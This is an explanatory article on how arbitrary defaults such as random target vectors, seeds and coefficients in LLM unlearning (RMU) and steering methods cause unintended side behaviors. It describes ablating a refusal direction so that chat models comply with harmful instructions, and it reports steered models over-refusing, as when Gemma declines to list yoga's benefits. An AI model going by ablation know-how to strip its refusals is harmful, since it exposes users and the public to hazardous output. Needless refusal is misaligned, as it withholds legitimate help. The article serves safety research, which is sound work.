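# Arbitrary defaults in AI safety techniques and the behavior they encode

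## Where safety techniques leave choices open

An arbitrary default is a setting that a method needs but whose value researchers do not justify by the behavior they want. Techniques for making large language models safer contain many of them. One method for removing dangerous knowledge pushes a model's internal state toward a random vector. Other methods add noise, start from a random seed, or multiply some quantity by a number taken from an earlier paper. Researchers mostly assume that a different value, such as another random vector or seed, would have produced much the same model.

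The assumption is often fair, but sometimes it is wrong. A technique can do what its designers wanted and still change something they never checked, such as how truthful the model is or how readily it refuses a request. An arbitrary default can cause this kind of change, which is called a side behavior. Most of the evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download and alter, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Outsiders can't run these experiments on closed commercial models because they can't access the internals.

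### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a probability for each possible next token. To write, it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Almost all of these models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in most of the models discussed here. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the standard form, where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of the token at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$:

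$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the text so far. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one position at a time. Both only add to the vector, so it is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a score for each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

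The additive design makes many safety techniques possible. If someone adds a vector to the residual stream at layer 7, it becomes part of the input to every later layer, combined with what the model's own layers contributed.

### From raw text to a model that refuses

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. It learns grammar, facts and skills, including some that its developers don't want it to have. The resulting model can continue text but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

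In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, usually laid out as conversations. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the training text is a much smaller and more carefully chosen set.

In preference training, people or another model judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments and then scores the language model's answers. Direct preference optimization trains directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model.

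Refusal training applies the same tools to requests the model should decline. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes the training's purpose as enabling models to decline inappropriate or unsupported requests. Its drawback is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless question.

### Concepts as directions

Much safety research works directly on activations. It relies on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. For example, shifting an activation along the direction for sentiment makes the text cheerful or sour, depending on which way it is shifted. A vector that points along such a direction is called a concept vector.

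Refusal is the standard example. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then used 32 further instructions of each sort to pick the most effective vector, $r$. When they added $r$ to the activations at its layer, models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. When they replaced every activation $x$ with $x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, which removes the component along $\hat{r}$ ($r$ scaled to length one), models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. They found such a direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

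The idea that every concept has its own direction is a working hypothesis with known exceptions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Some language models are clear counterexamples to the strong version, since they arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in addition problems in a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate some concepts well enough to be useful. The weak version is so loose that, as Lee and colleagues point out, an experiment can hardly refute it, and evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts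 or models.

Models can have more than one refusal direction. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions from 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of these vectors raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion, and the vectors differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. *Minionese* (2026) reviews further work in which cones of directions control refusal, and in which harmfulness has a direction separate from refusal. Checking that a random vector has no overlap with one refusal vector therefore does not rule out overlap with others.

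### Steering and unlearning in outline

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps: generating candidate directions, usually from contrasting prompts; selecting a direction, its layer and its coefficient (the number that sets its strength); and applying the direction. The paper's definition of steering also includes removing a direction, as in the refusal experiment.

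Unlearning changes a model's parameters through further training to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest, so it needs one collection of text to forget and another to retain. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of methods that push activations on the forget text toward a target vector while holding activations on the retain text near their original values. The best known of these methods is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from 2024.

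Unlearning research relies mainly on two multiple-choice tests. WMDP covers hazardous biology and cybersecurity and has four options per question, so a model that has forgotten all of this material should score about 25%. MMLU covers 57 general subjects, and a good unlearning method should not change a model's score on it.

### Four kinds of open choice

The defaults in these techniques fall into four kinds: random targets and directions, injected noise, seeds, and coefficients or normalizations.

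RMU is the clearest example of a random target. Its target is $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random vector of length one and $c$ is a coefficient. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the entries of $u$ as sampled from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Training shrinks the distance between the activations and this target, so the method needs a target. A researcher can't avoid the choice by picking a new $u$ at every step, because the model failed to forget when Dang and colleagues tried that. A draw is one sampled value of a random default, such as one particular $u$.

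*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* uses noise in training to make unlearned models more robust. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses it to test whether unlearning works. In roughly half of the test model's pretraining batches, one sequence had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.075 added to its input vectors. Training on such a sequence leaves a detectable trace, which a good unlearning method should erase. The noise level must be above zero for there to be a trace to look for, but it does not obviously have to be 0.075.

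A seed is the number from which a computer's random number generator starts. In a typical training run, it determines the order of the examples and the values of any random vectors. The generator needs a seed, so if the researcher doesn't choose one, the software does. *Forget What Comes Next* uses the same seed for all methods on a given benchmark. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much the results would change with a different seed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) runs each baseline unlearning method with four seeds.

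Steering requires choosing a coefficient, since a vector multiplied by zero has no effect. The coefficient means little without the length of the vector it multiplies, which depends on whether the vector was normalized. Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at its natural length. Joad and colleagues first scaled theirs to length one, then multiplied it by 100 in Gemma-2-9B and by 2.5 in Llama-3-8B. RMU's coefficient also varies widely, from 6.5 in the comparison by Dang and colleagues to 80 in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. A variant, Adaptive RMU, ties the length of the target to the length of the original activation, which replaces one free number with another, the scaling factor.

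### Why a default survives

Some defaults have been tested and held up. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) combined RMU with MEMIT, a method for editing facts, and found that the order in which they were applied hardly mattered. RMU changed layer 3 and MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8, so this separation might have explained the result. The researchers repeated the measurements with overlapping layers. Sensitivity to order was 0.04 or below on every measure in both arrangements. This suggests that the choice of layer doesn't affect whether order matters, but the test didn't cover other effects of that choice.

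The random direction in RMU is a similar case. Dang and colleagues report that the method's inventors argued that forgetting may come from making the activations longer, regardless of their direction. If so, the choice of direction wouldn't affect forgetting, but it might still affect truthfulness or refusal.

More commonly a value survives because it did well on the one result its authors were after. The same 2024 paper prints its search for RMU settings on Llama-3 8B:

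| Setting | Values searched | Value selected |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the retain term | [1, 10, 100, 1000, 10000] | 1000 |
| Layer to modify | [3, 17] | 3 |
| Maximum training batches | [100, 150, 200, 250, 300] | 250 |

*Composable Interventions* reports that most combinations either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its utility. The first is a failure to forget, which the paper measures with WMDP, and the second is a loss of general knowledge, which it measures with MMLU. A setting that did well on both benchmarks but made the model less truthful would have looked like a success. The table also has no row for the random vector, the coefficient $c$ or the seed, because everything outside the search kept the defaults from RMU's code repository.

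Other work follows the same pattern. Dang and colleagues chose the retain weights of their comparison methods using MMLU and WMDP scores. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework for comparing methods, tunes on the harmonic mean of a memorization score and a utility score, and acknowledges that nobody has settled which metrics should guide the selection. Money partly explains these choices. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tuned its methods on a cheap substitute score because one full evaluation pass cost about $180 in judge-model fees.

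Choosing steering settings by their effect on one behavior can miss their effects on others. Siu and colleagues picked each layer and coefficient by validation performance on the target behavior, then measured other behaviors. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. A coefficient chosen this way is well justified for hallucination, but its effect on political answers is arbitrary.

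The remaining reason is that researchers copy settings from earlier work. RMU's inventors worked at layer 7 in their 7-billion-parameter model, OpenUnlearning made layer 7 its default, and *Forget What Comes Next* kept it, citing both. Dang and colleagues also use layer 7, and explain that a full search over layers would take too much computation. Both papers did try a few other layers in side experiments, which many papers don't do. Siu and colleagues discard any steering setting that shifts the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than 0.1 in KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. They take that cutoff from Arditi and colleagues.

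Copying a setting from one method to another can make the methods harder to compare, even when comparability is the reason for copying it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) examined unlearning in models that handle images as well as text, where most benchmarks run every method under one training configuration. One such shared protocol supported contradictory conclusions about which algorithm was better. The paper proposes a separate search for each method, but someone must still decide which scores the search should count.

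## What it would mean for a choice to be uninformative

Researchers who copy a default without testing it usually assume that it is uninformative, meaning that it adds nothing of its own to the model's behavior. They could mean three things by this. Symmetry means that the sampling rule favors no value. Interchangeability means that every draw produces the same behavior. Inertness means that the default changes nothing, on average, except what the technique is supposed to change. A default can have one of these properties without the other two, and the usual argument for neutrality starts from symmetry alone.

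### Mean effects and draw effects

Suppose a researcher runs a technique several times, changing only the random vector, and after each run measures the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the score for draw $i$ and the score of the unmodified model. It has three parts:

$$\Delta_i = \mu + \delta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The mean effect, $\mu$, is the average change across all possible draws. The draw effect, $\delta_i$, is the difference from that mean due to the particular vector the researcher drew, so it averages zero over all possible draws. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is measurement noise, which comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and from randomness in the model's answers. For example, if a model answers 10% of harmful requests, a test with 100 requests has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so two draws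 that score 9% and 12% may have the same underlying rate.

Every behavior has its own $\mu$ and its own set of $\delta_i$. Interchangeability requires $\delta_i = 0$ for every draw, and inertness requires $\mu = 0$ for every behavior other than the goal. Symmetry does not appear in the equation because it describes how the researcher picks a vector, not what the model does with it.

A symmetric sampling rule isn't enough to make a default neutral. If every random vector makes a model 5 points less truthful, the draws are interchangeable, but the default still changes the model's behavior. If half of the vectors make the model 5 points more truthful and half make it 5 points less so, the mean effect is zero, and an average over many runs would look harmless. But a developer releases one model, made with one vector, and that model's truthfulness has shifted by 5 points. Symmetry isn't necessary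 for neutrality either. A researcher who always uses the seed 42 favors one value completely, which does no harm if all seeds lead to the same behavior.

It is tempting to infer inertness from symmetry. An isotropic rule makes every direction equally likely, so for each vector the opposite vector is just as probable, and their effects should cancel. They do cancel if the behavior responds linearly. For a vector of length $c$ in direction $u$, a second-order approximation of the change is

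$$\Delta(cu) \approx c\, g^{\top}u + \tfrac{c^2}{2}\, u^{\top}Hu$$

where $g$ contains the slope of the behavior in each direction and $H$ its curvature. Averaged over all directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, the slope term vanishes, but the curvature term becomes $c^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2d$, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along the axes. Slopes therefore produce draw effects, while curvature also produces a mean effect, which grows with the square of the coefficient. Behaviors with a floor are the extreme case. A chat model that answers 0% of harmful requests can't answer fewer, so any draw that changes the rate at all must raise it.

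### Symmetric with respect to what?

Symmetry is also hard to define. It rests on the principle of indifference, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Under this principle, alternatives have equal probability if nobody knows a reason to favor one over another. This works well for a die because the six faces are the obvious alternatives, but with a continuous quantity, someone has to decide which numbers to treat equally.

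The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the best-known example in *Calcul des probabilités* (1889). Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then pick a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points of the circle. How likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides? Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, goes through Bertrand's three answers:

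- Fix one end of the chord and choose its angle to the tangent uniformly between 0 and 180 degrees. The chord is long enough if it falls inside the 60-degree corner of a triangle with a vertex at that point, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a point uniformly along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. The chord is long enough if the point lies less than half a radius from the center, so the probability is 1/2.
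- Choose the chord's midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle. It has to fall inside a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

*Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (2018) points out that each method relies on a tacit assumption that a different pair of coordinates is uniform, and that the three assumptions contradict one another, even though each method looks like a fair way to choose "at random".

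The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue a single answer by demanding more symmetry. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer shouldn't depend on them. If $r$ is the distance of the midpoint from the center and $R$ is the radius, the requirements on orientation and size leave only densities of the form

$$f(r) = \frac{q\, r^{\,q-2}}{2\pi R^{q}}$$

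with $q$ still unknown. Setting $q=1$ gives the answer 1/2 and $q=2$ gives 1/4. The requirement on position then forces $q=1$. Jaynes also threw long straws at a circle on the floor, and the resulting chords fitted this prediction.

Drory objects that the meaning of "independent of position" depends on how one picks the chord. A long straw can cross two circles that lie some distance apart, but a stick balanced on the edge of a circle and allowed to fall can make a chord in two circles only if they touch at that point. When Drory applied the same three symmetries to the falling stick, he got an answer of 1/3. He then dropped a stick 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (33.9%) were longer than the triangle's side.

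*The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves more generally that indifference requires only that the distribution of chords stay the same under rotation, and that every answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with this. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2014), however, argues that the paradox has a solution and doesn't refute the principle of indifference. But that solution requires first stating exactly what undergoes the random process, and a researcher who writes only "we sample a random vector" has not done so.

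Statisticians have had much the same dispute about priors. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. An analyst who claims to know nothing might choose a flat prior, which spreads the probability evenly over the possible values. Suppose a standard deviation lies between 0 and 2. A flat prior gives a 1/2 chance that it is below 1. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it lies between 0 and 4, and a flat prior on the variance gives a 1/4 chance that it is below 1. But the variance is below 1 exactly when the standard deviation is, so the analyst can't have a flat prior on both.

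Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, trace the attempts to solve this back to the British scientist Harold Jeffreys. For an unknown standard deviation $\sigma$, Jeffreys used a prior proportional to $1/\sigma$. Rewriting it in terms of the variance $\gamma = \sigma^2$ gives a prior proportional to $1/\gamma$, which has the same form, so this conflict disappears. In 1946 he proposed a general rule:

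$$\pi(\theta) \propto \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$$

Here $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when the parameters $\theta$ change. Analysts who use this rule get equivalent priors however they write the parameters.

Jeffreys's rules sometimes conflicted. For a normal distribution with an unknown mean and an unknown standard deviation, his general rule gives $1/\sigma^2$, while his earlier rules give $1/\sigma$. He rejected the general rule's answer because, for a given amount of data, estimating ten unknown means would leave no more uncertainty about each than estimating one. He instead treated the means separately. According to Kass and Wasserman, he also came to see priors as conventions that scientists could agree on, like units of measurement, and not as the one correct description of ignorance. *Reference Analysis* similarly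 presents a later family, called reference priors, as consensus standards for scientific communication.

A convention makes results easier to compare, but it can still affect them. Kass and Wasserman concluded that Jeffreys's rules are reasonable when there is plenty of data, but that with few observations per parameter it is "dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution." Nearly twenty years later, in *LOST CAUSES IN STATISTICS II*, Wasserman noted that the number of parameters is now often very large and called noninformative priors a lost cause. The statistician José Bernardo, who defends such priors, told Irony and Singpurwalla that people who use them are too often unaware of what they imply.

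A random target vector is much like a prior, although it doesn't express a belief. Enough data will usually outweigh a bad prior in a Bayesian analysis, but more unlearning training won't necessarily correct a vector's effect on truthfulness or refusal, because no term in the training objective measures them.

The choice of description matters for vectors too. Sampling every entry independently and uniformly between -1 and 1 isn't isotropic, because it favors some directions over others. In two dimensions the points fill a square, and a narrow sector pointing at a corner holds twice as many of them as an equally narrow sector pointing at the middle of a side. RMU's entries lie between 0 and 1, so its vectors never have a negative entry. Activations also vary much more along some directions than along others. A researcher could first rescale the space so that the spread is equal in all directions,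 and then sample isotropically. In the original coordinates, the vectors would lean toward the directions in which activations vary most. Someone who followed Jeffreys would measure distance by the effect on the model's output probabilities and get a third distribution, although all three rules are symmetric in their own coordinates.

### Why a random vector might carry no concept

The case for treating random vectors as neutral nevertheless has real mathematics behind it. Spelled out, it goes like this:

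1. The random vector is isotropic.
2. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an isotropic vector is nearly orthogonal (at a right angle) to any given concept vector.
3. A vector that is nearly orthogonal to a concept vector doesn't affect the behavior that goes with the concept.
4. So a random vector carries no concept and has no side behaviors.

The near-orthogonality is easy to derive. Let $u$ be the random vector and $w$ the concept vector, both of length one, so that their cosine similarity is $u^{\top}w$. An isotropic rule has no preferred axes, so we can rotate the coordinates until $w$ lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just $u_1$, the first entry of $u$. The squares of the $d$ entries add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which gives

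$$\mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{typical } |\cos| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For $d = 4096$, the width of Llama-3-8B, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for judging whether two steering vectors are related, and gets values between 0.014 and 0.018 for three models that produce both images and text.

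Dang and colleagues bound the chance of a larger overlap. Their Proposition 1 concerns a vector $u$ drawn uniformly from the unit sphere and a concept vector $w$ of length one:

$$P\big(|u^{\top}w| \le \epsilon\big) \;\ge\; 1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right) \quad \text{for } \epsilon > \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2}{d-1}}$$

The proof uses Lévy's lemma, according to which a function that varies slowly over a high-dimensional sphere is close to its average at almost every point. The cosine with $w$ is such a function, and its average is zero. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance that the cosine's absolute value exceeds 0.05 is at most 1.2%, and the chance that it exceeds 0.1 is below three in a billion. Dang and colleagues also measured the cosines between random vectors and their directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, and found them small and clustered around zero.

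The derivation requires an isotropic vector, and researchers can lose that property after sampling. If they try several vectors and keep the one with the best benchmark score, that vector is no longer a random direction. Tuning the other settings around a random vector has a similar but milder effect. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compared steering vectors for particular languages with random vectors, and searched for the best layer, scale and position for both. On a multilingual math test, the language vectors scored 65.87 and random vectors of the same length scored 62.43. The paper warns that the search can partly adapt even random directions to the task, which makes them a less neutral baseline than they appear.

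### Many concepts, and concepts with many dimensions

The proposition covers one concept vector, fixed in advance. A model represents a great many concepts, and someone worried about side behaviors cares about all of them. For $N$ concept vectors, the expected number whose cosine with $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in size is at most about $2N\exp(-d\epsilon^2/2)$. Setting this to 1 gives a rough size for the largest cosine:

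$$\epsilon_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N)}{d}}$$

With 10,000 unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between a random vector and any of them is about $\sqrt{2\ln(20{,}000)/4096}$, or 0.07. This is small, but more than four times the typical cosine, and the concept it belongs to changes from draw to draw. A researcher who checks a random vector only against refusal and truthfulness would probably miss that concept.

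Nearly orthogonal directions can still overlap slightly. The squared cosines of $u$ with any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to exactly 1. If those directions stood for 4,096 concepts, $u$ would contain a little of each one.

Some concepts, including refusal, also occupy more than one direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites evidence that removing the known refusal directions from a steering vector doesn't fully restore safety. If a concept occupies $k$ of a model's $d$ dimensions, its typical overlap with a random vector is $\sqrt{k/d}$. When $d$ is 4,096, the overlap is about 0.016 for a concept with one dimension and 0.05 for a concept with ten.

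For other behaviors, a single vector may be a poor summary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared the activation differences from individual pairs of training examples with the steering vector computed from their average. Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in a consistent direction. When they don't, a random vector orthogonal to the computed vector can still affect the behavior, because the computed vector captures only part of the model's representation of the behavior.

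### From a small cosine to a change in behavior

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a nearly orthogonal vector has no effect on behavior. The component added to the residual stream along a given concept is the cosine multiplied by the coefficient $c$, so its typical size is $c/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.1 for the lowest RMU coefficient mentioned earlier, 6.5, and 1.25 for the highest, 80. At the higher setting, the largest component across 10,000 concepts would be about 5.6. Joad and colleagues steered refusal in Llama-3-8B with a vector of length 2.5. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different models and layers, but it suggests that a random vector can be negligible at one published setting and not at another.

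One result from Dang and colleagues illustrates how a large coefficient can give a random vector a large effect. Besides pushing activations toward a vector, they tested a method that trains the model to remove the component along a vector. With a random vector this should do very little, since one random direction accounts for about 1/4096 of an activation's squared length. But their formula multiplies the removed component by a coefficient, which they set to 450 in an experiment on forgetting the text of books. The component is typically 1/64 of the activation's length, so the model is trained to change the activation by about seven times its length. The score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 67.7 to 2.1 with the random vector, but only to 60.6 with a truthfulness vector.

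A random vector adds about the same amount, $c/\sqrt{d}$, along every direction, but the model's activations vary little along some directions and a lot along others. A push of 1 is a tenth of the normal variation where activations vary by 10, and ten times the normal variation where they vary by 0.1, even though the cosine is 0.016 in both cases. The better measure is the vector's component along a direction divided by the natural spread of activations in that direction, which the proposition doesn't bound.

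The later layers are also nonlinear. Most transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before the attention and MLP parts read it. Suppose an activation has length $m$ and someone adds a vector of length $c$ that is exactly orthogonal to both the activation and the refusal direction. The new length is $\sqrt{m^2+c^2}$, so after rescaling, the refusal component is smaller by the factor

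$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+c^2}}$$

If the added vector is as long as the activation, every existing component of the activation shrinks to 71% of its size. If it is twice as long, they shrink to 45%. This shrinkage hardly depends on the added vector's direction, so averaging over more draws won't remove it. It could also be part of why RMU works, since its inventors suggested that forgetting comes from longer activations. The same shrinkage could weaken refusal, and researchers have seen random vectors increase compliance with harmful requests in several open models.

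### What near-orthogonality does support

Much of the argument holds for small coefficients. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates a model's output as a linear function of its activations and estimates that 86 to 94% of a random perturbation falls in directions that have no effect on the output. The rest produces scattered changes that average out across tokens, whereas a real steering vector shifts the output consistently. In the paper's experiments, perturbations orthogonal to a steering vector barely changed scores for the target trait, even when the perturbations were about as long as the steering vector.

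This is good evidence that a random vector won't imitate a chosen concept. It is weaker evidence that the vector has no effect, partly because the estimate is a share of squared length. Measured by ordinary length, the visible part is still 24 to 37% of the perturbation. The linear approximation also becomes less reliable as the coefficient grows.

In unlearning experiments, Dang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a refusal vector as the target, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.8% to 100%. With a random target, they rose to 4.8%. A random target of moderate length therefore probably won't make a model refuse everything, and the sampling rule gives no reason to predict whether a particular draw will make refusals slightly more or less common.

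The choice of random vector may matter for side behaviors that don't correspond to any chosen concept. In the same paper, the unmodified Mistral-7B always gave a valid answer when asked whether a positive text was positive or negative. After unlearning with a random target, it gave neither answer for 93.2% of the texts. The same treatment barely affected Zephyr-7B, whose rate of invalid answers went from 4.1% to 4.7%. A second Mistral model with a random target, tested on negative texts, failed on only 0.5% of them. A single score like 93.2% isn't enough to distinguish a mean effect, where most random targets would do this to Mistral at that coefficient, from an unlucky draw of this vector. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the run with other vectors and keep everything else the same.

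## The random target in unlearning

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, first released RMU under the name CUT, with a target meant to represent ignorance instead of a random one. They gave the model the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a topic such as bioterrorism or penetration testing, and subtracted the expert activation from the novice one. Training then pushed activations on hazardous text along the resulting vector. They thought the direction mattered: "If we misspecify the direction, we may degrade the model in unintended ways."

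In further experiments, CUT seemed to work because it made activations longer, whatever their direction, so the researchers replaced the novice vectors with random vectors of the same length and renamed the method RMU. On Zephyr-7B, CUT had reduced accuracy to 29.3% on the biology part of WMDP and 24.9% on the cybersecurity part, with 57.0% on MMLU. RMU got 31.2%, 28.2% and 57.1%. Scores on a test of conversational quality were also close, at 7.20 out of 10 for CUT and 7.10 for RMU.

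This is decent evidence that the two kinds of target are interchangeable for forgetting, general knowledge and conversation. Li and colleagues did not measure truthfulness or refusal, so their original worry about unintended damage remained unresolved. RMU has become a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, still compares a new unlearning method with it.

### The training procedure

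RMU training works as follows:

1. Sample a vector whose entries are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, scale it to length one, and keep this $u$ until training ends.
2. Make two copies of the model, freeze one and train the other.
3. Run hazardous text through the copy in training and measure the squared distance between its activations at layer $l$ and the target $c\,u$.
4. Run ordinary text through both copies and measure the squared distance between their activations at the same layer.
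5. Add the two distances, with a weight $\alpha$ on the second, and adjust the parameters to make the sum smaller. Repeat for a few hundred batches.

If $h_\theta$ is the activation in the copy being trained and $h_0$ the activation in the frozen copy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\big\|^2$$

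where $x_f$ is text to forget and $x_r$ is text to retain. Li and colleagues used biology papers and hacking-related documents from GitHub as forget text, and Wikipedia articles as retain text. They changed only the MLPs in layer $l$ and the two layers before it. Both terms act on the same parameters, so the model can satisfy both only by treating hazardous text differently from other text.

The settings varied a lot between models, while the results were similar:

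| Model | Layer | $c$ | $\alpha$ | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Unlearning lowered scores on some subjects related to the forgotten ones, which the MMLU averages don't show. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%.

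### Why the answers turn to nonsense

After RMU, a model often answers hazardous questions with gibberish. When Li and colleagues pressed an unlearned Yi-34B on a hacking question, it produced little except commas, colons and the letter A.

An explanation comes from an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind *Beyond forgetting*. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, assume that training succeeds completely, so that every token of a hazardous text has the activation $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error with variance $\eta$. Let $g$ stand for the later layers, $J$ for their slope at $c\,u$, and $W$ for the final step that turns activations into scores for the next token. The scores then approximately follow a normal distribution:

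$$\mathcal{N}\big(W g(c\,u),\; \eta\, W J J^{\top} W^{\top}\big)$$

The mean is the same for every hazardous prompt. The later layers receive almost no information about the question, and the differences between prompts are mostly error.

Dang, Pham and colleagues add that a larger $c$ could make the scores more random, because the variance of $c\,u$ grows with $c^2$. But this variance is between draws of $u$, and $u$ is fixed within one trained model, so $W g(c\,u)$ is a constant there. A larger $c$ might make two models with different draws produce different nonsense without making either one more erratic.

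The coefficient has a clearer effect on how far training turns the activations. Suppose an activation of length $m$ starts at a right angle to $u$, and training moves it halfway to $c\,u$. Its cosine with $u$ is then

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+m^2}}$$

The alignment is 0.45 if $c$ is half of $m$, and 0.89 if $c$ is twice $m$. Using a linear approximation of the later layers, Dang, Pham and colleagues also conclude that alignment rises with $c$. In their experiments, the forget part of the loss failed to converge when the activations were longer than $c$, which made RMU less effective in the middle and later layers.

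Depth matters for a second reason. The same researchers added a fixed noise vector $\xi$ to the average activation $h$ on forget text and measured the relative change in the output of later layers:

$$\Phi = \frac{\|g(h+\xi)-g(h)\|^2}{\|g(h)\|^2}$$

In Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, disturbing the activations changed the output less at deeper layers, so scrambling it there takes a longer target vector. Dang and colleagues therefore proposed Adaptive RMU, which ties the target's length to the activation's. With a truthfulness vector as the target, *Beyond forgetting* used a coefficient of 14 at layer 7, 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30.

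### Every draw points mostly the same way

RMU's sampling rule is far from isotropic. An entry drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, and the product of two independent entries has a mean of 1/4. Let $a$ and $b$ be two draws with $d$ entries each, before scaling. Their inner product is about $d/4$ and their squared lengths are about $d/3$, so

$$\cos(a,b) \approx \frac{d/4}{d/3} = \frac34$$

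The reason is that all draws lean toward the direction in which every entry is equal. Write $\hat{1}$ for the vector of ones scaled to length one. Then

$$\cos(a,\hat{1}) \approx \frac{d/2}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{d/3}} = \frac{\sqrt3}{2} \approx 0.87$$

These figures hardly vary in 4,096 dimensions. The standard deviation is about 0.005 for the first cosine and 0.0025 for the second, so almost any two draws have a cosine between 0.735 and 0.765. Isotropic draws would have cosines around 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.016.

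Each draw is therefore approximately

$$u \approx \frac{\sqrt3}{2}\,\hat{1} + \frac12\,v$$

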